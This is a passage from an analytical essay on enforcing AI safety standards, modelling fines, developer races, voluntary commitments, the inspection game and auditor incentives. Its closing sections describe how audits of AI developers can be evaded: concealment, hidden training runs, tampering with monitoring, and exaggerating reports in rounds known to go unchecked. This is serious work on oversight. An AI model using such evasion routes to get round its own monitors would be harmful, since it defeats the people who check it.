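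The gain from releasing a model a week early differs from a week's revenue. The developer's older models keep selling in the meantime, some customers will buy the new one a week later, and serving customers costs money. Alphabet and Meta also earn most of their revenue from advertising. But a week's lead might win customers who stay for years, which would raise the gain. Nobody outside the company knows the true figure, so the table covers gains from a thousandth of a week's revenue to all of it.

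| Gain as a share of one week's revenue | G | q needed in California (F = $1 million) | q needed in New York for a repeat violation (F = $3 million) | q needed in the EU (F = $1.56 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | 100% | 33% | 0.06% |
| 1% | $10 million | Impossible | Impossible | 0.6% |
| 10% | $100 million | Impossible | Impossible | 6.4% |
| 100% | $1 billion | Impossible | Impossible | 64% |

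"Impossible" means that the gain from not complying exceeds the fine, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be fined. California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of this developer's revenue.

A middle guess may be more realistic. If the new model raises revenue by 5% and the developer keeps half of that after costs, a week's delay costs it $25 million. The EU's maximum fine then deters the breach if q, the probability of a sanction, is at least 1.6%. None of the three states' fines for a single violation is large enough to deter it. Even if all three imposed their maximum fines for the same repeat violation, the developer would pay only $7 million. New York's original $30 million fine for repeat violations would have deterred the breach only if q were at least 83%.

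If the early release instead won customers worth 1% of annual revenue for three years, the gain would be $1.56 billion before costs. That equals the EU's maximum fine, so fines would offset the gain only if the Commission caught every such breach and imposed the maximum each time.

State fines could add up if a court counted many violations. SB 53 sets a maximum fine per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations, and an attorney general might argue that each skipped test or false statement is a separate one. To offset a gain of $25 million with q at 25%, fines would have to total $100 million. That would take 100 maximum fines in California, or 34 in New York or Illinois.

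The state laws put the most pressure on the smallest companies they cover. On the same assumptions, a developer with revenue of $520 million would gain only $250,000, so California's fine would deter it if q were at least 25%. The EU's fine grows with revenue, so the q needed to deter a developer is about the same for small and large ones. It may be lower for Alphabet or Meta, because their fines would be a share of all their revenue, including advertising, while the gain would come only from AI.

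Illinois's yearly audits will raise q, the chance that a breach is punished, but the cap on fines will still be too low. If an audit finds half of all breaches and the attorney general punishes half of those, q is 25% and the expected fine for a first violation is at most $250,000. A perfect audit with certain punishment would raise that maximum to $1 million, still far below $25 million.

The EU has the opposite problem, because its fines are large but nobody knows how often the Commission will examine releases. On the same assumptions about detection and punishment, the Commission would have to examine about one release in sixteen to deter a breach worth $25 million if it always imposed the maximum fine, and nearly two in three if it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum.

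## Competing developers: a model of voluntary commitments with sanctions

The calculations so far considered one developer alone, but in a race, the gain from breaking a standard depends on what rivals do. Skipping tests gives a developer a lead only over rivals that run them, and a sanction that slows one developer helps another. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled such a race in *To regulate or not*, and later added sanctions and voluntary commitments to the model.

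### The race

Two firms compete to dominate a market with AI. The first to complete W development steps wins a prize B, and firms that tie share it. In each round, a firm plays safe or unsafe. A safe firm completes one step and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe firm pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. Each round, the firms also divide market income b in proportion to their speed.

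An unsafe firm may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of this is r if the firm plays unsafe in every round, and half of r if it plays unsafe half the time.

The usual settings are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Two safe firms finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 a round. Each also earns 2 a round from the market and pays 1 for precautions, for a total of 51 a round. An unsafe firm needs only about 67 rounds to finish. Against a safe rival, it gets the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and 2.4 a round from the market, if it avoids disaster. The safe rival gets only its small share of the market. The table shows a firm's average earnings per round.

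| The firm's own play | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | (1 − r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 152.4 × (1 − r) | (1 − r) × (sB/2W + b/2) = 77 × (1 − r) |

The firms in this model do not work out their best strategy. They imitate. In a population of 100 firms that race in pairs, a firm now and then compares its average earnings with another's and may copy what the other does. The chance that it copies is

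1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings))

where β measures how strongly firms respond to success. With β at 0.1, a firm copies another that earns 10 more per round 73% of the time, and one that earns the same 50% of the time. Occasionally a firm tries a strategy at random, so no strategy dies out for good.

Which strategy wins in the long run depends mostly on risk dominance. The safe strategy is risk-dominant if the two payoffs in its row add up to more than the two in the unsafe row. In a large population, one safe firm among unsafe ones is then more likely to convert the rest than one unsafe firm among safe ones.

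### Three zones of risk

The prize is so large that the market income and the cost of precautions hardly matter. If we leave them out and measure payoffs in units of a safe firm's half-share of the prize (B/2W, or 50 a round), the safe row becomes 1 and 0, and the unsafe row becomes 2s(1 − r) and s(1 − r).

Two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones when

1 > s(1 − r), which means r > 1 − 1/s

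Imitation favours safe play when

1 + 0 > 2s(1 − r) + s(1 − r), which means r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5 these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide the possible races into three zones:

- In the high-risk zone, above 0.78, firms as a group do better with safe play and imitation leads them to it without any regulator.
- In the middle zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, the group would do better with safe play, but imitation makes unsafe play the norm.
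- In the low-risk zone, below 0.33, the group does better with unsafe play and imitation produces it.

If cutting corners triples a firm's speed, the thresholds rise to 0.67 and 0.89.

The middle zone contains both games from the earlier two-developer example. Below a disaster probability of about 0.67, a firm earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it is a coordination problem in which mutual safety is an equilibrium but unsafe play is risk-dominant. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium even above 0.78, because a lone safe firm loses the prize. Firms that imitate others and occasionally experiment leave this equilibrium, but two firms that each expect the other to play unsafe could stay in it.

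Han and colleagues tried two remedies that fail in a short race. One is a conditional strategy, in which a firm plays safe first and then copies its rival's last move. This doesn't shift the thresholds, because an unsafe rival's early lead is enough to win. The other is a chance in each round that someone discovers unsafe play, in which case the unsafe firm loses that round's market income. Even certain discovery doesn't shift the thresholds because, as with the US state fines, the penalty is too small relative to the gain. The firm loses at most 2.4 a round in pursuit of 150.

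They also studied races so long that the prize hardly matters. With nobody checking, firms as a group profit more from speed when the probability of disaster is below 0.5, but conditionally safe firms outcompete unsafe ones once it exceeds 0.25. Between those two values, firms are more cautious than would maximize their joint profit, which is the reverse of the conflict in a short race. Most arguments about racing AI developers are based on a short race, as is the rest of this model.

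### Punishing every unsafe firm

A penalty that affects the prize works better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a safe firm that can slow an unsafe rival from the next round on, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This also slows the punisher. In the middle zone, such punishment reduces unsafe play, most of all when it slows the punisher a little and the target a lot.

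In the low-risk zone, the same punishment makes firms worse off. If the disaster probability is 5%, two unsafe firms earn about 73 each per round, while two safe firms earn 51 each. If punishment makes every unsafe firm fall behind, safe play takes over and average earnings drop by 30%. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the middle zone, but would need to know r and s, which nobody knows for a new technology.

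Rewards, which helped safe firms move faster, did not suppress unsafe play in the low-risk zone. In the middle zone, they usually worked less well than punishment. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unclear and punishment when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

The over-regulation problem is smaller than this suggests, partly because the model counts only what the firms earn. On that measure, innovation is desirable even when two firms each run a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster costs outsiders h times what it costs the firms, all else equal, the lower threshold becomes 0.33/(1 + h). It falls to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the firms do, and to 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. The model also leaves out the benefits to customers of getting the technology earlier, which would raise the threshold.

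The other reason is that the model averages earnings over rounds, which favors speed. Two unsafe firms win the same prize as two safe ones, but a third sooner, and averaging over rounds treats them as if they could start another equally valuable race at once. If we count earnings per race instead, two safe firms do better at any disaster probability above about 0.6%, and the low-risk zone almost disappears. An AI company may well have another product to build, so the time saved is worth something, but probably less than it is in the model.

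### Letting firms commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) looks for a rule that works in all three zones without anyone measuring the risk. Before the race, each firm may commit to playing safe, at a small cost per round. The commitment takes effect only if both firms make it. Only a firm that breaks its commitment is sanctioned, so a firm that never commits can play unsafe without punishment.

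The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | Play when both firms have committed | Play otherwise | Punishes cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed safe (AS-in) | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Committed punisher (PS) | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Committed cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Uncommitted safe (AS-out) | No | Does not arise | Safe | No |
| Open racer (AU-out) | No | Does not arise | Unsafe | No |

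Under peer punishment, the firm that kept its word slows the firm that broke its word, but loses some speed itself. Under institutional punishment, a body outside the race, such as the EU or the UN, slows the cheating firm without slowing the honest one, and the model no longer includes the committed punisher strategy.

The rule works because committed firms race against open racers. At a disaster probability of 0.6, an open racer earns 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, against any opponent in the table except an uncommitted safe firm. Committed honest firms also earn 0.6 against open racers, but they earn 1 with each other, less the small cost of committing. They therefore do better on average, and others copy them. At a disaster probability of 0.05, the open racer earns 1.43 and two committed firms still earn 1, so firms stay out. In general, commitment beats open racing when 1 is greater than s(1 − r),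 which is also when the group prefers safety. Firms' choices to join or stay out therefore follow the group's interest without a regulator having to know r.

Han and colleagues simulated all five strategies competing. Open racers dominated in the low-risk zone and committed punishers in the lower part of the middle zone. At higher risks, playing safe without committing was most common. They compared these results with a system in which everyone faces punishment for unsafe play, whether or not they made a commitment. That system suppressed speed across much of the low-risk zone when punishment did little harm to the punisher and a lot to the punished, a problem that commitments removed. When punishment was inefficient, unsafe play persisted across much of the middle zone, though commitments reduced it.

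Inefficient punishment also lets committed cheats succeed. In the efficient case, a punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to lower the cheat's by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the punisher wins. In the inefficient case, both lose 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5 and wins. A developer that halts its own launch to fight a rival in court could end up in the same position as the inefficient punisher.

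Institutional punishment gave similar results. A cut of 0.5 instead of 1 caused less over-regulation where sanctions applied to everyone, but was less effective in the middle zone.

Commitments work in this model only if firms that break them are sanctioned. Without a sanction, a firm that keeps its commitment and meets one that breaks it is back in the original race, where unsafe play wins throughout the middle zone. The White House Accord includes a commitment but no sanction, so in this model firms would sign it without changing how they behave. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could provide the sanction, and that an international body would probably have to apply it in a global race.

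### When some breaches go unpunished

In the commitment model, every breach is sanctioned. In practice, auditors miss some breaches and regulators drop some cases. The following calculation therefore extends the model by supposing that an institution sanctions a breach with probability q. Han and colleagues did not publish this extension.

In this example, two committed firms race with s = 1.5, a disaster probability of 0.6 and a very large prize. The sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, starting near the beginning of the race. If both firms cheat, the institution catches both or neither, as Han and colleagues assumed in their original model for races with many firms. The unit is again a safe firm's half-share of the prize per round.

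1. If both comply, each earns 1.
2. If one complies and the other cheats, the honest firm earns nothing unless the institution acts. If it does, the cheat drops behind and the honest firm takes the whole prize, worth 2. On average the honest firm earns 2q.
3. The cheat in that race wins alone if it escapes sanction, which is worth 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, after allowing for disaster. It gets nothing if sanctioned. On average it earns 1.2(1 − q).
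4. If both cheat, each earns 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 without a sanction and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with one. The average is 0.6 − 0.4q.

Safe play is risk-dominant when

1 + 2q > 1.2(1 − q) + 0.6 − 0.4q

The right-hand side simplifies to 1.8 − 1.6q, so the condition becomes 3.6q > 0.8, or q > 0.22.

Under the same payoffs, a firm with foresight would comply once q reaches 1/6, or about 0.17, if it expects its rival to comply. If it expects the rival to cheat, it would comply only once q reaches 0.25. Between those values, mutual compliance and mutual cheating are both equilibria, and above 0.25 only mutual compliance is.

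A sanction probability of 0.22 is much lower than the probability of 1 implicit in the model, which is encouraging for voluntary standards. It is also much higher than the 0.05 in the earlier worked example. If an auditor finds half of the breaches at the firms it examines, and a regulator punishes half of those it finds, the auditor has to examine 89% of firms to reach a sanction probability of 0.22.

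The threshold depends on the risk of disaster:

| Disaster probability | Sanction probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 |

The less firms have to fear from disaster, the more enforcement a commitment needs. The assumption that the institution catches cheating firms together matters little. If it catches each one independently, the threshold at 0.6 rises only to about 0.24.

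The kind of penalty matters much more. A speed cut works partly because the honest rival then wins the prize. If the institution instead lets the cheat win and then fines it everything it has won, the rival gets nothing, and safe play is risk-dominant only if q is above 0.44, twice the threshold for a speed cut. If a speed cut leaves the cheat faster than an honest firm, no sanction probability is high enough at this level of risk, because the cheat still finishes first.

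Sanctions that slow a firm down also have to come early. An unsafe firm completes 75 of its 100 steps in the first 50 rounds. If the sanction begins then, the firm needs another 50 rounds for the last 25 steps and ties with its honest rival. If the sanction begins any later, the unsafe firm wins. A case that goes through an investigation and appeals could easily miss that deadline, even if the firm is certain to be found guilty. Medicine avoids the problem because, as Han and colleagues point out, a vaccine developer can't collect the prize until it has shown the authorities evidence of safety. An AI developer can usually collect it as soon as the product is released.

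### More rivals

With more firms in the race, it becomes likelier that at least one of them cuts corners and wins. For N firms, the upper threshold is

1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With s at 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 for two firms to 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. The lower threshold stays at 0.33, so the middle zone widens to cover almost all values above 0.33.

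The paper on commitments covers only two firms and leaves larger groups to future work. Extending the calculation above to five committed firms, again assuming that all cheats are caught together, raises the sanction probability needed from 0.22 to about 0.34. A commitment among more firms is also harder to bring into force. If it lapses whenever one firm declines, a single refusal releases all the others, as Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice would have done. A commitment that binds its signatories even if others decline avoids this, but the signatories may then lose the race to a firm that stayed out.

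There is little direct evidence on how the number of competing developers affects safety. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of the race in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In games with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the group grew. Some of the models recalled the rules well but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what companies would do.

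### Do people behave like the firms in the model?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the race as an experiment with 338 participants. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with a maximum disaster probability of 10%, 60% or 90%. The winner received a prize of 100, and only a winner could suffer the disaster.

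The experiment's payoffs differed somewhat from the original model's because playing unsafe did not shorten the race. With these payoffs, always playing safe becomes risk-dominant at about 66%, so unsafe play should have been much more common at 60% than at 90%. But Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two, and people often played unsafe even at 90%.

The state of the race did predict unsafe play. Participants were more likely to play unsafe when they were behind and after their opponent had played unsafe. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings need to be replicated. An imitation model with conditional strategies and a lot of random behaviour did reproduce the overall pattern. This supports imitation as a rough description, but it does not support the sharp thresholds at 0.33 and 0.78.

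If companies react in the same way, one visible breach could set off others even where safety is the better choice by the numbers. But unlike participants in an experiment, companies have staff to estimate risks and months to decide, and their losses would be far larger.

### Knowing the risk, and losing the race

In the model, developers imitate strategies based on average earnings across many races, including those that end in disaster. A real developer sees only a few rivals, most of which have not yet had a disaster. At a disaster probability of 0.4, six in ten unsafe winners avoid disaster and earn 1.5 times as much as a safe pair. A developer that copies these survivors will play unsafe, even though safety is better for the group at that level of risk.

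The same difficulty weakens the main attraction of voluntary commitments, which is that the regulator no longer has to know r. The firms have to know it instead. A firm that estimates the disaster probability at 0.2 when it is really 0.5 will stay out in good faith, and its rival's commitment then lapses. Developers' estimates of the danger differ by more than that.

Han and colleagues found the same thresholds in a short race even when a disaster also hurts the safe rival, although shared danger solved the problem in the earlier example of two developers. In their model, a disaster can take only what a firm has earned in the race, and a safe firm that is losing has earned almost nothing. In the earlier example, an accident cost each developer 150, separate from what it earned in the race. That example is closer to the truth if a serious accident would damage the whole industry's existing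 business.

Developers may not race at all. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that the incentives of firms, governments and users can lead to cooperation on safety as well as to races. If developers do race, the loser may still get part of the prize, but much of the model's result depends on the assumption that the winner takes all of it. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the upper threshold for two firms would fall from 0.78 to about 0.53, and firms would choose safety unaided in almost half of the range of risks instead of less than a quarter.

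## Audits: how often they happen and what they find

The compliance condition and the race model both treated the chance of an audit as fixed, but in practice somebody chooses it. Audits cost money, and an auditor that expects to find nothing has a reason to do fewer of them. Once developers notice that audits have become less frequent, they have a reason to break the standard.

### The inspection game

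Game theorists call this problem the inspection game. A developer decides whether to break a standard, an auditor decides whether to examine that developer, and neither knows the other's choice when making its own. Suppose that an audit finds every breach and that a penalty always follows. A developer that breaches the standard gains G, but loses F if audited. An audit costs the auditor k, and catching a breach is worth v to the auditor, perhaps as a fee, a promotion or harm avoided.

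If F exceeds G and v exceeds k, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A developer that expects an audit complies, but an auditor that expects compliance skips the audit to save money. The developer then expects no audit and breaches the standard, which gives the auditor a reason to audit again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each party randomizes with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Let a be the probability of an audit, as before, and x the probability of a breach.

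1. The developer is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain: a × F = G, so a = G/F.
2. The auditor is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of an audit: x × v = k, so x = k/v.

The developer's gain from breaking the standard and its penalty if caught determine how often the auditor audits, while only the auditor's costs and rewards determine how often the developer breaks the standard.

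Suppose a breach is worth 20 million dollars, the penalty is 100 million, an audit costs 1 million and catching a breach is worth 4 million to the auditor. The table shows this case and what happens when one number changes. When there are many developers, the breach rate is the share that break the standard.

| Case | Audit rate | Breach rate | Breaches that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 25% | 20% |
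| Penalty doubles to 200 million | 10% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Gain doubles to 40 million | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| Cost of an audit halves to 0.5 million | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Value of a catch doubles to 8 million | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate and leaves the breach rate unchanged. If developers responded to the heavier penalty by complying more, auditors would find too few breaches to justify their costs and would audit less until breaking the standard was worth the risk again. The share of developers who break the standard without being caught rises slightly, because fewer auditors are looking.

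*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) argues that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police rather than the penalties for criminals. For an AI standard, the equivalent is to make audits cheaper or to reward auditors more for what they find.

The paradox appears only when the penalty exceeds the gain, a limit that matters for the laws now in force. New York's maximum fine is $3 million, far below the $25 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by releasing a model a week early, so that developer would break the standard even if an audit were certain. With the same auditor, raising the fine to $50 million would cut the breach rate from 100% to 25%, but raising it beyond that would not lower the rate further.

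A lower detection rate, d, raises both the audit rate, a = G/(d × F), and the breach rate, x = k/(d × v). In the example, a fall in d from 1 to 0.5 doubles the audit rate to 40% and the breach rate to 50%. At 0.25, an audit breaks even only if every developer is breaking the standard. Below that, audits always lose money, so the auditor stops auditing and every developer breaks the standard.

An auditor may also be worse off for examining a developer that has complied. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to challenge the answers. The second model, which acts as the auditor, receives an extra penalty when it challenges a good answer. If examining a compliant developer cost the auditor in our example an extra million dollars, perhaps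 in lost business, the breach rate under the paper's formula would be 40% instead of 25%.

Agarwal and colleagues note that parties who learn by trial and error won't necessarily settle at the mixed equilibrium, and that audits and breaches may keep rising and falling in turn. To address this, they keep adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced false answers on a programming test by up to 52%. A regulator can also revise auditors' pay, but perhaps only once a year and after political debate.

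### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

The main reply to Tsebelis is that an auditor can commit to an audit rate in advance instead of deciding each time whether to audit. If it announces that it will examine 21% of developers, and they believe it, a developer that breaches the standard gains $20 million but faces an expected penalty of $21 million, so every developer complies. The auditor spends an average of $210,000 per developer, compared with $200,000 in the mixed equilibrium, where a quarter of developers broke the standard.

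If the penalty is doubled, an announced audit rate of 10.5% is enough. A heavier penalty now saves money on audits without reducing compliance, which is the trade-off Becker described.

Such a small margin is enough only if the auditor knows precisely how much a developer gains from a breach. If a breach is worth $25 million, an audit rate of 21% won't deter it. A rate of 30% would deter every breach worth less than $30 million and would cost $300,000 per developer.

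Auditors also have the same credibility problem as developers. Once every developer complies, each audit costs a million dollars and finds nothing, so the auditor, or whoever funds it, is tempted to shrink the programme quietly. A fixed schedule in law, such as the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, makes that harder than a policy the auditor can change on its own.

Formal models support the case for commitment. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without a good reason. The hospital does better by committing to an audit strategy before employees act than in any equilibrium where both sides choose at once. The model also assumes that heavy penalties hurt the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive, so the heaviest penalty isn't automatically the best one.

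*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a case closer to AI standards, in which an auditor checks whether companies remove people's data from trained models on request. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, so companies are tempted to do it incompletely. In the model, audits are more cost-effective when the auditor discloses how intensively it will inspect. The auditor can also inspect less as deletion requests increase, because companies then remove data less thoroughly and are easier to catch. The detection rate thus depends partly on how badly a developer behaves.

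An auditor should announce how often it will check but not when. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its system in twelve rounds, four of which an auditor checks. A company that knew which four could report honestly in those rounds and exaggerate by five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never saw a discrepancy. When the auditor picked the rounds at random and in secret, it found discrepancies. Because the company is a simple program, the test shows that this strategy can work but doesn't measure how often real companies use it.

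### Is the paradox real?

People respond to penalties more than Tsebelis's result implies. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two laboratory experiments in which some participants could offend and others could inspect. When the penalty was heavier, inspectors inspected less, as the theory predicts, but offenders also offended less. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to people not fully thinking through how the other side will react.

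Theorists have also modified the inspection game. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter*, based its payoffs on empirical studies of criminal justice and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) revisits the question using an evolutionary model with a limited number of players.

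AI companies may behave more as the theory predicts than laboratory participants do, but regulators rarely adjust their audits as quickly as it assumes. After fines rise, developers could comply more for several years before anyone cut the audit budget. The safest lesson from Tsebelis is that regulators who raise penalties should also protect the audit budget.

### Paying auditors to look hard

An auditor can keep to its schedule and still do shallow work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023; revised journal version, Bova et al., 2024) models what happens when a government pays private auditors but cannot tell good ones from bad ones. It builds on the AI race model from the previous section.

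The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must have an auditor. A thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a superficial one catches none. Without government money, a thorough auditor loses 1 unit for each company it examines and a superficial one breaks even. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.

Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditional, meaning they are safe only under a thorough auditor.

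Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay auditors. A bounty pays the auditor only for catching an unsafe company. A vigilant payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. The table gives an auditor's net payoff when the payment is 1.2 units, the amount the researchers used.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, superficial auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, superficial auditor |
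|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

(The −0.57 comes from squaring the detection rate: −1 + 1.2 × 0.6². This fits an auditor that oversees two rivals and keeps its payment only if it catches both.)

Under the bounty, a thorough auditor does worse than a superficial one in every row. A bounty above 1.67 would make thoroughness profitable against companies that are always unsafe, since 0.6 × 1.67 is 1. But those companies would soon learn to act safely whenever they saw a thorough auditor, leaving the auditor no violations to catch. Auditors would then stop investing in thoroughness and companies would return to unsafe play, however large the bounty.

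The vigilant payment rewards a thorough auditor when companies behave well. With conditional companies, a thorough auditor earns 0.2 and a superficial one earns nothing, because the superficial auditor's clients play unsafe and the government reclaims its money. In the simulations, many but not all auditors became thorough in the middle zone of risk, where companies as a group would do better with safety but imitation leads them away from it. When companies have been reliably safe for a while, a superficial auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2, so auditors become superficial and unsafe play can return.

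The bounty fails in the model because companies see how good their auditor is before they act, whereas a developer in the inspection game has to guess. If companies couldn't see the auditor's quality, the formula from the inspection game would apply, and a bounty of 3 would limit unsafe play to 1/(0.6 × 3), or about 56%. A bounty of 6 would halve that. Real developers probably know a lot about an auditor's abilities, since they negotiate the scope of its work and watch it being done, but they can't know everything it will try.

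Bova and colleagues also object to bounties because an auditor paid only for finding breaches has a reason to exaggerate them, especially once companies behave well. The same danger arises without a formal bounty if a reputation for finding breaches wins auditors new clients.

#### How large the payment has to be

Under the vigilant scheme, an auditor prefers to be thorough when

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

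Here g is the payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of a superficial and a thorough auditor before the payment, and p_l is the superficial auditor's detection rate. With profits of 0 and −1 and a detection rate of zero, g must exceed 1, the extra cost of doing the work properly. If superficial auditors caught half of unsafe companies, g would have to exceed 1.33, because they would lose the payment less often.

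This condition assumes that the government eventually learns of every breach an auditor missed. If it learns of only a share m of them, a superficial auditor that catches nothing keeps its payment with probability 1 − m, and the condition becomes g > 1/m. This has the same form as the developer's compliance condition. If the government discovers one missed breach in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost of a thorough audit.

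#### The best detection rate

In their example, Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 0.6 worked best. At a lower rate, companies play unsafe in cases where the group would do better if they played safe, and at a higher rate, they play safe in cases where speed would be better. The figure should not be used as a target for AI audits, because it assumes that auditors slow the companies they catch to half speed and, like the race model, it counts only what companies earn. Large harms to outsiders would justify a higher rate.

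Both versions of the paper print the conditions for the middle zone the wrong way round. The correct conditions are that safe play is risk-dominant when p, the probability of avoiding disaster, is below 1/(3s), and that the group prefers safety when p is below 1/s. These match the thresholds in the previous section and the graphs in the journal version.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to submit regular pollution audits and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories over two years.

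The experiment kept the old system for a randomly chosen half of the plants and changed several things at once for the other half. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

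Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of reported readings lay just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The law and its penalties were the same for both groups. Plants cleaned up because the chance that an audit would reveal the truth had risen, as the compliance condition predicts for an increase in d. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so a regulator that adopts only one of them shouldn't expect the full result.

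The reform was easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI, for two reasons. An engineer can measure dust again with a standard instrument, and a second reading that disagrees with the first is good evidence against the auditor. The plants also had to let the auditor in.

### How much an AI audit can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, though in describing the levels they are frank about what such audits miss. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose.

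| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, through the interface that customers use; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
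| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Negligence; favourable test results picked from many; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed systems; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
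| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

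The levels show why a single detection rate can be misleading. An AAL-1 audit may be quite good at finding a dangerous ability that the developer overlooked. But if the developer knowingly skipped a safeguard and wrote documents to cover it up, the audit's detection rate is close to zero, because the auditor takes most of what the developer says on trust. The compliance condition concerns this kind of deliberate breach.

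An AAL-1 audit also provides little evidence about whether a company kept its promises. The auditor typically concludes that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of some dangerous ability. An AAL-2 auditor can repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure, at least for the model being audited. A standard that promises "an outside audit" without stating the level could mean either.

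Even a thorough examination of one model can give a false picture of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that cover a well-behaved public product but not a riskier internal model. Companies also change filters, tools and instructions after release, so an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days.

Audits costing several million dollars a year are a small expense next to the $25 million that the developer in the earlier example gained from a single early release. But the auditor decides how thorough to be based on its own costs and rewards. If an AAL-1 audit costs $450,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million, the more thorough audit costs an extra $550,000. Under the vigilant scheme, if the government discovers one missed breach in ten and an AAL-1 audit misses every deliberate breach, the auditor would need $5.5 million at stake on each audit to justify that expense. METR,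 one of the best-known evaluators, has between 21 and 50 staff, Brundage and colleagues estimate, and could hardly afford to wait years for sums of that size.

#### What auditors could see at the end of 2025

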